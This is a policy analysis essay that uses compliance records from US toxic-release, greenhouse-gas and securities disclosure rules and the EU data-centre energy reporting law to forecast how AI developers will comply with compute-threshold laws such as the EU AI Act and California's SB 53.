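# What low compliance with mandatory environmental disclosure predicts for frontier AI compute reporting

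## What pollution inventories and compute reporting laws require

Mandatory environmental disclosure laws require companies to tell a government how much pollution they release, and the government usually publishes the figures. The United States has a public register of toxic releases under a 1986 law and has collected greenhouse gas figures since 2010. More recently, the European Union and several American states have written AI laws that depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Compliance with the pollution laws has often been poor, with companies failing to file, filing late or filing wrong figures. That record is a reasonable starting point for predicting how AI developers will behave under the newer laws, provided the two kinds of law are alike in the respects that matter. They differ in who has to report, what the report contains and who gets to read it.

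### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, killed thousands of people around a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. A month later it emerged that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, and in 1985 another leak there sent dozens of people to hospital. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 to these events. Under section 313 of the Act, industrial facilities report their releases of listed chemicals every year to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

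The duty to report falls on each facility, so a company with twelve plants may have to file twelve sets of reports. A facility must report if it meets all three tests in EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*. It must have at least ten full-time employees or their equivalent, which EPA translates into 20,000 working hours, be in a covered industry, and manufacture, process or otherwise use a listed chemical in a quantity above the reporting threshold.

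The usual reporting thresholds are 25,000 pounds a year for manufacturing or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds for otherwise using it, according to *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting*, EPA's justification of the paperwork to the White House budget office. Chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue, such as lead and mercury, have lower thresholds. The list now has 794 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, up from the 581 and 30 that GAO reported in 2007.

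These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a facility handles, while the report covers what happens to it. A plant that processes 30,000 pounds of a listed solvent has to report even if it recaptures nearly all of it. Using 9,000 pounds of the same solvent to clean machinery does not trigger the requirement, even if all of it evaporates. A manager can therefore often tell from purchasing records whether the plant must report, before anyone has estimated a release.

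For each chemical above its threshold, the facility files Form R, which lists how much went into the air, into water, onto land, underground and off site, and how much the facility recycled, treated or burned for energy. If only a small amount of the chemical ends up in waste, the facility may instead file the much shorter Form A, a certificate with no release quantities. EPA estimates that 25,271 facilities file 84,290 forms a year, which takes them 3.8 million hours and costs them $304 million, or about 150 hours and $12,000 per facility. EPA itself spends $3.6 million, or about $143 per facility, which suggests that it can give each report little individual attention.

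Facilities must submit their reports for each calendar year by 1 July of the next, according to EPA's *Reporting for TRI Facilities*. Since January 2014 they have had to file online, through software with built-in data checks.

Section 313 lets a facility base its TRI figures on monitoring data it already collects under other laws or, where such data are not readily available, on "reasonable estimates". It does not require any monitoring beyond what other laws demand. One plant may therefore report a figure measured by an instrument in its smokestack, while a neighbouring plant multiplies its output for the year by an emission factor, an average release per unit of production taken from published tables. The facility enters a code on Form R to show which method it used.

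The register's main purpose is to make the data public. EPA now publishes a preliminary dataset within weeks of the July deadline, and a final one with a national analysis within seven months. GAO found that the tax authorities used the register to identify companies that release ozone-depleting chemicals and owe a tax on them, states used it to calculate fees and plan for emergencies, and local groups used it to learn what nearby factories emit. Any of these users can notice when a plant that reported last year is missing from this year's data.

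EPA can also require reports from a facility that doesn't meet the usual criteria, based on factors such as the toxicity of its chemicals, its proximity to a population centre or its history of releases.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

A second federal register covers greenhouse gases. Congress ordered it through the appropriations act for fiscal year 2008, and EPA says about 8,000 facilities must report to it each year. *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026), from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, lists three groups: industrial sites that emit 25,000 metric tons or more of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, suppliers of fuels and industrial gases whose products would release that much, and sites that inject carbon dioxide underground.

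Whether an industrial site must report generally depends on the same quantity it would have to report, its emissions. A site therefore has to estimate its emissions to learn whether it must report them, and one that underestimates them by enough drops out of the register altogether. Laws triggered by training compute share this feature, but the TRI mostly does not.

In September 2025, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced a proposal to end most of the programme. EPA (2025) argued in its press release that the programme had no direct link to any potential regulation and no material effect on health or the environment, and that ending it would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. The proposal would permanently end reporting duties for 46 source categories. Most oil and gas operations would have nothing to report until reporting year 2034, according to an EPA (2025) fact sheet.

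EPA has not finalised the proposal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and in October *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (EPA, 2026) moved it again. As of December 2026, the programme therefore remains law, but no facility has yet had to report its 2025 emissions.

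*With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a mid-2026 survey by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that numerous companies urged EPA to keep the federal greenhouse gas reporting programme at least in part, because they need the figures to satisfy foreign governments or to show that their products are low in carbon. New York adopted its own mandatory programme in December 2025 and expects the first reports in June 2027. But at least nine state programmes borrow from the federal rule, and several of these cite no fixed version of it, so a repeal could leave them without the requirements they borrow. Colorado has agreed to accept reports after its own March deadline because the federal filing software is out of date for most reporters.

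### Training compute and the laws that turn on it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The similar-looking term FLOPS usually refers to a rate, operations per second. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about twelve days to reach 10^25 operations and nearly four months to reach 10^26. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and developers have more than one way to count the operations.

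Legislators chose this quantity for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical means for enforcing such rules, summarizes earlier writers' arguments for it. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips. The number of operations roughly tracks how capable the resulting model is. A regulator can use this count before anyone has tested the model.

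Compute reporting is any legal duty to tell a government about a training run, its compute or the crossing of a compute threshold. A law may require the developer to report the amount of compute, as a factory reports its tonnage of pollution, or it may use compute only to decide who is covered and require something else, such as a safety plan. Of the four existing laws in the table below, only the European one clearly requires developers to report their training compute to a government.

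| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Main duties | Must the developer file a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; keep technical documentation; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | In effect yes: as evidence in the notification, and in the documentation on request |
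| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No: compute decides who is covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same compute and revenue lines as in California | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No: compute decides who is covered |
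| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, applies from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's; annual independent audits from 2028 | No such duty known |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results; report clusters | For clusters, their total capacity; for training runs, not expressly |

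Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It is then classed as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. A developer that has planned a sufficiently large run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run has finished. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

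Article 52 calls for the information necessary to demonstrate that the model has met the condition. It does not mention a compute figure, but where the condition is a number of operations, it is hard to see what else would demonstrate it. Annex XI of the Act explicitly requires the technical documentation to include the computational resources used in training, and gives the number of floating-point operations as an example. This documentation stays with the provider until the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, requests it. Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP must keep it too, though many openly released models are exempt.

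According to the European Commission's published answers to companies, the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement following a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how autonomously the model operates and which tools it can use. This designation power resembles EPA's power to add a single facility to the TRI, but the EU rules make less information public. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk and keeps the notifications and documentation confidential, so outsiders can see that a model is missing from the list but have no filed figure to dispute.

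California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is covered by the European rules but not by SB 53. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents.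 None of these provisions requires developers to report the number of operations, so each developer makes the count and determines whether it exceeds 10^26 without sending the figure to the state.

New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the same design. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 considered a developer's spending on compute as well as the number of operations, but later amendments replaced that test with California's compute and revenue thresholds. The news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers ahead of the January start. Registration gives New York a list, which California lacks, of the companies that accept that the law applies to them, though it will omit any company that wrongly believes itself exempt. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster identified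 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor may well want to see how a company counted its compute, but showing those records to an auditor does not file a compute figure with the state.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the nearest thing to a federal compute register in the United States. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training activities, how they protected the finished models, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location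 and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, a rate at which a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Ansari still treats the order as proof that compute reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that its accuracy and completeness were never tested against companies determined to evade it. Fifteen months without a final rule seems weak evidence even that reporting is workable.

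Ansari also observes that European and American rules both rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The American states rely on developers even more, because the figure never leaves the company.

### Three ways for a report to fail

Commentators often describe obedience to a reporting law with one percentage, the compliance rate. At least three separate failures can hide inside it.

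Non-filing is the failure to submit a required report at all. The coverage rate is the share of those legally required to report who did. An analyst can calculate it by number of reporters or weight it by the quantity each must report, and the two results can differ widely. A 2006 EPA rule change illustrates the gap, although it involved no breach of the law. EPA let more facilities use the short Form A and estimated that this would affect less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. GAO calculated that more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 detailed reports, about a quarter, could disappear. Both figures described the rule fairly, because the reports at stake came from facilities with small releases. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

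The coverage rate is also hard to measure. The reports received give only the numerator, and the denominator includes companies that the authority may not know about. Someone has to find the companies that failed to report by other means, without counting facilities that were not required to report because they have nine employees or fall just under a threshold.

Late filing means submitting a required report after its current legal deadline. Because deadlines can be extended, lateness can be a poor measure of how old the information is. After EPA's two extensions, a greenhouse gas report for 2025 that reaches the agency on 10 March 2027 will be on time, although the old deadline was nearly a year earlier.

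Misreporting is submitting a report whose figures are wrong, by error or by intent. It can be lawful, since section 313 allows a TRI facility to make a reasonable estimate from a published emission factor, and that estimate may be far from what the facility released. Averages can also hide misreporting. If one plant reports double its true releases and another with the same true releases reports zero, their average is still correct.

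An invented example shows how the failures combine. Suppose that the facilities subject to some law release 1,000 tons in a year. Those that file hold 80% of the true quantity, or 800 tons. Of that, 90% arrives by the deadline, which leaves 720 tons. The filed figures average 70% of the truth, so the reports on the authority's desk on the day of the deadline add up to 504 tons:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.504

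The authority learns of about half of the pollution on time. Yet an official could announce 90% compliance by counting how many filers were punctual, or 80% by counting coverage. If the late reports are as inaccurate as the rest, they raise the total to 560 tons, and it rises no further. The missing 440 tons consist of 200 for which nobody filed a report and 240 that filers left out of their figures.

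The same 504 tons could also result if every facility filed on time but reported only half its pollution, or if the facilities responsible for half the pollution never filed and the rest reported exact figures. Correcting the figures in the first case would take measurement, while finding the missing facilities in the second would take inspectors, business registers and publicity.

One missing report affects coverage more when there are fewer reporters. It barely changes the coverage rate among the TRI's 25,000 facilities, but among ten AI developers it lowers the rate from 100% to 90% by number. If the missing developer accounts for 40% of the group's training compute, coverage by compute falls to 60%.

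The same counting error can lead to misreporting under one law and non-filing under another, depending on what each law requires the developer to file. Suppose a developer with ample revenue has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a model, but its engineers mistakenly count 0.9 × 10^26. Both figures are far above the European Act's threshold, so the company notifies the Commission but misreports its compute by giving a figure that is a quarter too low. Under California's law, the mistaken count falls below the threshold. If the company has trained no other model above that threshold, it publishes no framework and sends the state no risk summaries, which is non-filing, and the state has no figure from which anyone could discover the mistake.

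## Pollution reports that were never filed or came late

Estimates of a coverage rate depend on finding the companies that never filed, usually from other lists, such as business directories or permits under other laws. Agencies' own lists tend to be too short. In 2001 EPA's enforcement office counted about 41.1 million regulated entities. EPA's Office of Inspector General, its internal auditor, examined that figure in *Limited Knowledge of the Universe of Regulated Entities Impedes EPA's Ability* (2005). The auditors compared current data for six major programmes with the enforcement office's database and found 35% more entities than the database held, according to *The Role of Information in Policy Implementation* (Andarge, 2020), a dissertation on companies that regulators do not know about. The database therefore held about 74% as many entities as it should have (1 ÷ 1.35). If some of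 its entries were businesses that had since closed, it was missing more than a quarter of the live ones.

Turnover is part of the trouble, with Andarge citing entry and exit rates of 7% to 8% a year in American manufacturing, where only 55% of new firms survive five years. Regulators rely on companies to identify themselves, typically by applying for a permit, but a company that never applies also avoids inspection. Andarge studied farms in Maryland, which must file plans for managing the nutrients they put on their land, and found that farms with a higher probability of being on the state's registry were more likely to comply. (Two summaries inside the dissertation state the opposite, apparently by mistake.) An authority that surveys only the companies on its own list will therefore tend to overestimate compliance.

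*Availability of Information about Airborne Hazardous Releases from Animal Feeding Operations* found that people living near large livestock farms often could not get the release reports that American law requires. The researchers believed that farms had mostly failed to report, but their method could not rule out that local officials had reports and did not hand them over.

### The missing third of the Toxics Release Inventory

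The best-known estimate of non-filing dates from the TRI's early years. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the register because the 1986 law required it to, and one of its senior officials presented the results to a Senate subcommittee in June 1991. More than 19,000 facilities had reported their releases for 1988, Peach (1991), in *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, told the senators. EPA and the states estimated that at least 10,000 others should have done so. The implied rate of non-filing is

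10,000 ÷ (19,000 + 10,000) = 34%

Peach also gave a round figure of 30,000 for the facilities that owed a report, which puts the non-filing rate at 33%. GAO estimated a rate of at least 36% from data it obtained from 39 states. With 19,000 filers, that would mean about 10,700 facilities had not filed. At best, then, about two thirds of the facilities that owed a report filed one. The agreement between these figures is limited evidence that they are accurate, since state officials contributed to all of them and may have relied on the same guesses. Some states put their own non-filing rate well above 50%.

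Counting only known offenders would have given a much lower rate of non-filing. By March 1990, EPA's regional offices had identified 403 non-filers, compared with 19,000 filers, which gives a rate of about 2%. Both rates describe the same register at about the same time, and the difference between them consists of facilities that nobody had found.

The two-thirds figure overstates compliance in one respect, because it counts facilities rather than reports. A factory that handles five listed chemicals above their thresholds owes five reports, but it is counted among the 19,000 even if it filed only one. When EPA's regional offices checked the data of 27 filers, they found some that had not reported every chemical they should have. Peach explained that this could happen innocently, because chemicals often reach a factory under trade names that differ from the names on the official list, and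 suppliers do not always give accurate information about what their products contain.

These figures also come from only the second year of reporting, when companies had had little time to learn about the law, so the rate is not firm evidence about later decades. An early rate may be more relevant to AI laws that are themselves one or two years old, although thousands of metalworking shops are much harder to inform about a law than the companies covered by AI laws.

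Peach explained the missing reports by saying that many facilities "are unaware of, or are ignoring, these requirements". GAO's report, *Toxic Chemicals* (1991), added that many small and medium-sized facilities did not know they had to report. Neither document estimated how many facilities were unaware of the law and how many were ignoring it. That distinction matters a great deal for predicting compliance with compute reporting, because a frontier developer with a legal department is unlikely to be unaware of the requirement.

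### Ignorance and evasion in Minnesota

In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (1996), the political scientists Brehm and Hamilton tried to separate the two explanations using data on Minnesota facilities in 1991. Their first difficulty was that authorities see only the violations that someone has caught, and these depend on where inspectors look as well as on who breaks the law.

Enforcement records can give a misleading picture of which factories fail to file. Suppose 100 large factories and 100 small ones all owe a report. Ten of the large ones fail to file, and inspectors catch eight of them because they visit large sites often. Forty of the small ones fail to file, and inspectors catch eight of those too. The records show eight violations in each group, so size appears to make no difference, even though the small factories fail to file four times as often.

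When inspectors reach most sites, an analyst can set a minimum and maximum for the share with violations. *Watchdog* (Borst 2026, E&E News) reported that EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661. Assuming inspectors missed nothing at the sites they visited, the share of all sites with violations was between 68%, if every uninspected site was clean, and 88%, if none was. The same method is useless for the early TRI because EPA, which had found 403 offenders, did not have a full list of the places left to inspect.

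Brehm and Hamilton instead used a modified form of detection-controlled estimation, a statistical method that Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, had set out a few years earlier. It treats breaking the law and being caught as separate events and estimates both at once. The Minnesota study needed a third element as well, because many facilities did not have to report at all. In outline, a model of this kind has three probabilities for each facility:

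- *c*, the chance that the law covers it
- *v*, the chance that it fails to report if it is covered
- *d*, the detection probability, the chance that the authority finds out if it fails to report

An analyst can observe three outcomes, leaving aside facilities that file without having to:

- the facility files: *c* × (1 − *v*)
- the authority catches it not filing: *c* × *v* × *d*
- nothing happens: (1 − *c*) + *c* × *v* × (1 − *d*)

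The last line combines facilities that were not required to report with those that failed to report and were not caught. To separate them, the analyst lets each of the three probabilities depend on traits of the facility or the inspectors, then finds the weights on those traits that make the observed outcomes most likely. This works best when some trait affects only one of the probabilities.

Tax audits show how to estimate violations that inspectors miss. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, used individual records from special audit programmes that the US tax authority ran in 1982 and 1985. The model had one equation for how much people evaded and another for the fraction the examiner found. Examiners differed in how much they detected. If two examiners handle similar taxpayers and one finds twice as much evasion, the other must be missing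 at least half. Feinstein used the results to scale up the audit findings into an estimate for the whole country.

After accounting for detection, Brehm and Hamilton compared how well two kinds of traits explained violations: those associated with a firm's not knowing the TRI's requirements and those associated with deliberate evasion. They had expected ignorance to matter as much as evasion, but the ignorance variables explained violations better. The violators tended to be small facilities that released small amounts of toxic chemicals or transferred small amounts elsewhere.

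Both traits are consistent with ignorance of the rules. A workshop with fifteen employees is unlikely to pay anyone to read environmental regulations, and if its solvent use is only slightly above the reporting threshold, its owner may not know that it has to report to a federal register of toxic releases. If plants were evading the rules to avoid bad publicity, the ones that failed to report should instead be the largest polluters, since they have the most to hide.

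The inference is still indirect, since size can stand for things other than ignorance of the law. Filling in the forms costs an average of about $12,000 per facility by EPA's current estimate, which weighs more on a small firm than on a large one. A small firm may also correctly expect that no inspector will ever visit. The study cannot distinguish an owner who knows the law and makes that calculation from one who has never heard of it, or from a manager who suspects that the plant owes a report and prefers not to check. The method can correct for uneven detection, but it cannot show what anybody knew, and it provides little information about any group of facilities that inspectors never catch. The study also covers only one state in one year. Its finding seems solid on which facilities failed to report and somewhat less solid on why.

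If the missing facilities were mostly small polluters, the TRI captured much more than two thirds of the pollution. Filers reported 6.2 billion pounds for 1988, or about 326,000 pounds each. Suppose, for illustration, that the average non-filer released a tenth as much. The 10,000 missing facilities would then account for about 330 million pounds, or 5% of the total, and the TRI would have covered 95% of the pollution by weight but only 66% of the facilities. A register missing a third of its reporters in this way can still be a good guide to national totals, though not to pollution from small local facilities. Compute reporting has less of this protection, because a law with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations already excludes small developers, so any non-filer is a large one.

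Large organisations can also know the law but not their own quantities. An order from President Clinton required federal facilities to report to the TRI, starting with their releases for 1994. *An Analysis of 1994 Air Force Toxic Release Inventory Reporting* surveyed Air Force facilities in that first year and found that whether they reported was influenced by whether the person responsible was confident that the data used to calculate the thresholds were complete, and by whether those data came mainly from the Air Force's standard supply database. The Air Force had lawyers and a direct order from the president, but its reporting still depended on the state of its stock records. An AI company whose teams keep separate logs of their training runs could have a similar problem.

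Statistical estimates of this kind need hundreds of cases, so they won't work for ten AI developers. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists intensive study of a small part of the population as another way to measure violations. An authority overseeing ten companies could study all of them this way if it could identify them.

### Listed companies that did not disclose their penalties

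American securities law provides a better test for well-advised companies. Companies whose shares trade on US stock exchanges must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At the time of the research described here, they had to disclose environmental sanctions of $100,000 or more, no matter which regulator had imposed them.

Andrea Romi, an accounting researcher, studied a large sample of sanctions that EPA imposed between 1996 and 2006, excluding those under the Superfund programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites (University of Arkansas press release, *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions*). *Study*, a summary in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, reports that 72% of the companies had failed to tell the SEC about their sanctions. EPA had earlier estimated a failure rate of 74% among companies in pending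 legal proceedings that could lead to a sanction of similar size. The two figures are very close, but they refer to somewhat different groups, so neither quite confirms the other.

The company filed a report but left out the penalty, like a TRI facility that reports only some of its chemicals. An investor trying to learn about the penalty would find no more than if the company had filed nothing.

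Romi avoided the counting problem that GAO had faced. EPA's enforcement records supplied the denominator, a list of sanctioned companies, and the SEC's files showed which of those companies had disclosed their sanctions. Any authority can measure non-filing this accurately if a second government body keeps a record of the same events.

Ignorance is a weak explanation for why only 28% of companies complied. A company knows when it has just paid a six-figure penalty, and listed companies employ securities lawyers to prepare their filings. Romi called the omissions direct and intentional violations and offered two reasons for them. The SEC had historically not made this rule a priority, so companies that broke it suffered no consequences. Companies that did disclose also lost value on the stock market and fared worse than those that did not.

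The stock market result needs careful interpretation because companies chose whether to disclose. Romi found that the size of the penalty influenced that choice, along with the firm's environmental performance and its industry. If companies tended to disclose their worst cases and omit minor ones, part of the fall in share prices would reflect the severity of the disclosed cases, and a company that disclosed a small penalty might have lost very little. Lax enforcement also only partly explains the omissions, because it lowers the risk of omitting a penalty but doesn't give companies a reason to do so.

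The pattern also does not prove that 72% of these companies decided to conceal something. In a large corporation, the plant manager who settles with the EPA and the lawyer who drafts the annual report may work in different states and for different subsidiaries. The lawyer may never hear of the penalty, just as information about the Air Force's chemical purchases did not always reach the person filling in the form. Or the lawyer may hear of it but misread the rule, which sets a fixed sum, and conclude that $100,000 is too small to interest investors in a company with billions in sales. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate reporting in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, also influenced disclosure. That influence is consistent with either concealment or oversight, because the Act gave executives more reason to fear a false filing and also made companies improve their internal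 record-keeping.

Andarge gives a theoretical reason to expect even law-abiding companies to delay deliberately. In many regulatory systems, a first offence brings only a warning. Andarge's model predicts that under such a system, a company that the authority knows about will draw up the required plan but delay carrying it out until an inspector complains. A company that thinks it probably isn't on the authority's list will delay even drawing up the plan.

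The securities case is more useful than the missing third of the TRI for forecasting what ten AI developers will do. It shows that sophisticated companies can break a disclosure rule on a large scale when the authority takes no interest and the disclosure is embarrassing. Disclosure may not be embarrassing for AI companies. A pollution penalty is bad news in itself, while a notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations is public evidence that a company has built something powerful, which it may be about to advertise anyway. The incentive to stay silent would have to come from what follows the notice, such as the duty to assess risks and the attention of a regulator. The EU's energy reporting law for data centres, covered in the next section, provides more direct evidence about large technology companies.

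### Late reports and old information

Just after a deadline, a report that will be filed late can't be distinguished from one that will never be filed. J. J. Keller's *What if I was supposed to report but didn't* (2023) advises a facility that discovers it should have been reporting to the TRI to submit a Form R for each year in which it exceeded a threshold. If a factory does this after four years, four missing reports become four late ones, and the coverage rate for those years rises retrospectively. GAO noted in 1991 that some non-filers submitted their reports after an inspection, and that EPA still took action against them. GAO's estimate of 36% therefore describes only one point in time. Calculating the rate of late filing would require the date on which EPA received each report, including reports that arrived after the count ended.

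The age of the data matters to the people who use it, and missed legal deadlines account for only part of that age. An annual report is already old when it is due because it covers events going back to the start of the previous year. The regulator may then postpone the deadline, as EPA has done twice for reports on 2025 greenhouse gas emissions.

| Report | Deadline | Age of the information at the deadline |
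|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1 July of the following year | 6 to 18 months |
| Greenhouse gases, original deadline for 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 3 to 15 months |
| Greenhouse gases, current deadline for 2025 | 10 March 2027 | 14 to 26 months |
| EU AI Act notification | Two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider knows it will | 2 weeks or less |

EPA's extensions added 344 days, more delay than almost any careless company would have caused. Publication adds a further wait. The TRI releases of 1988 became public in 1990, when they were between one and three years old. *Toxic Releases and Risk Disparity*, a study of which communities live with industrial pollution, put the lag between reporting and public release at about three years, which would make the oldest information in a new dataset more than four years old. EPA now publishes preliminary data within weeks, which has removed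 most of that wait without any change in the factories' behaviour.

How much the delay matters depends on what the information is for. Pollution data keep some of their value for decades, since lead stays in the soil and a factory that released a solvent last year is probably still releasing it. A researcher studying long-term trends can wait three years for a dataset, but a fire brigade planning for an accident needs to know what is on the site now.

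AI models change faster than factories. Suppose a developer releases a new leading model every February and August, and the law requires an annual report on the TRI's timetable. The report on the February 2027 model would be due on 1 July 2028. The developer would have replaced that model eleven months before the deadline and its successor five months before it. An authority that wanted to examine the company's most capable model before its public release would learn nothing useful from the report, even if it was punctual and accurate. An extension of 344 days would add a delay of almost two more model generations.

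The old report would still be useful. Customers often keep using a model after its developer has released a better one, and nobody can recall a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. A record of how much compute past models took also helps a government decide where to set its threshold, and it could serve as evidence if a company turns out to have broken the law. A year's delay is tolerable for those purposes, but a report needed for intervening before a release is useful for only weeks or a few months.

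The AI laws set their deadlines in days, evidently for this reason. Under the European Act, a company that trains a model for three months and tests it for two more could send its notice ten weeks late and still leave the Commission some time before release. If the company released the model as soon as training finished, the same delay would defeat the purpose of the notice.

Late notices are harder to detect under short deadlines of this kind than under the TRI's. Every facility in the TRI has the same deadline, 1 July, so anyone with last year's list can see on 2 July who is late. The European two-week period starts with an event inside the company, when the model crosses the threshold or somebody there knows that it will. A developer that notifies the Commission in June and says it first knew in late May appears to be on time. If its engineers had settled on the size of the run in February,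 the notice is more than three months late, but the evidence for that is in the company's own planning documents.

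## The EU's energy reporting law for data centres

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in September 2023, is the environmental disclosure law closest to compute reporting. It covers the data centres where companies train and run AI models, and requires operators to report how much energy and water these sites use. The operators range from firms with a single server hall to the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Some hyperscalers also train their own AI models.

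Data centres must report if they have at least 500 kW of installed IT power, which is roughly what their servers, storage and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. As with the TRI's thresholds, operators can look up the figure that determines whether they must report.

According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), operators must report each site's name, owner, location, type and opening date, along with 24 indicators. These include floor area, total energy use, IT equipment energy use, water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Operators file through a national system where one exists and otherwise directly into a European database. The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024. Later reports are due by 15 May each year.

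In the first year, an operator could leave out its energy, water, heat and renewable figures if it gave reasons. Figures on computing equipment were also optional that year, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). An operator that had measured nothing could therefore have met most of the duty by describing the building and explaining why the figures were missing.

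### How many sites filed

The consultancy EY and two research institutes assessed the first round for the Commission. By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, they had reports from 770 sites. They estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, which gives

770 ÷ 2,199 = 35%

Other accounts, such as IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, put the rate at 36% of eligible sites. National rates varied enormously:

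| Country | Estimated data centres | Sites that filed | Share | Filers above 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% | 30 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
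| All 27 countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

Six countries, including Czechia, had no usable reports. In Ireland, about one in seven sites filed a report. Germany has an estimated 21% of the EU's sites but supplied 44% of the reports, and without it the EU's reporting rate falls to 25%.

Calling all 2,199 data centres "eligible" is an overstatement. The study team started from Data Center Map, an online directory in which operators list themselves, and added figures from national associations and other sources. A voluntary directory misses sites, probably including many server halls that companies run for their own use. The team also could not separate sites above 500 kW from smaller ones, most of which do not have to report. The 770 filers also include smaller sites. Only 608 reported installed power above 500 kW, and most of the others were smaller or left the figure out.

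The coverage rate among sites that the law requires to report could therefore be well below or well above 35%. If all 2,199 sites exceeded 500 kW, the rate would be 28% (608 ÷ 2,199). If only half did, it would be 55%. If half did and the directory had also missed 500 large sites, it would be 38%. Nobody can narrow this range because, according to the European Commission study, there is no comprehensive register of operators across the member states. The difference between countries is more certain than the overall rate, because the directory would have to be wrong by a factor of about five to explain the gap between Germany and Ireland.

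All these rates count large and small sites equally. The mean reporting site used 19.8 million kWh in the year and the median site 8.0 million, so a minority of large sites accounts for much of the energy. A single hyperscale campus that doesn't report could therefore leave out more energy use than dozens of server halls.

### The quality of the figures

About 97% of the sites that filed reported their total energy consumption and 96% reported that of their IT equipment, although they could have omitted these figures. But about seven sites, only 1% of those tested, reported that their IT equipment used more electricity than the whole building. In Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the two research institutes, cited such cases as a sign of how poor the data sometimes were.

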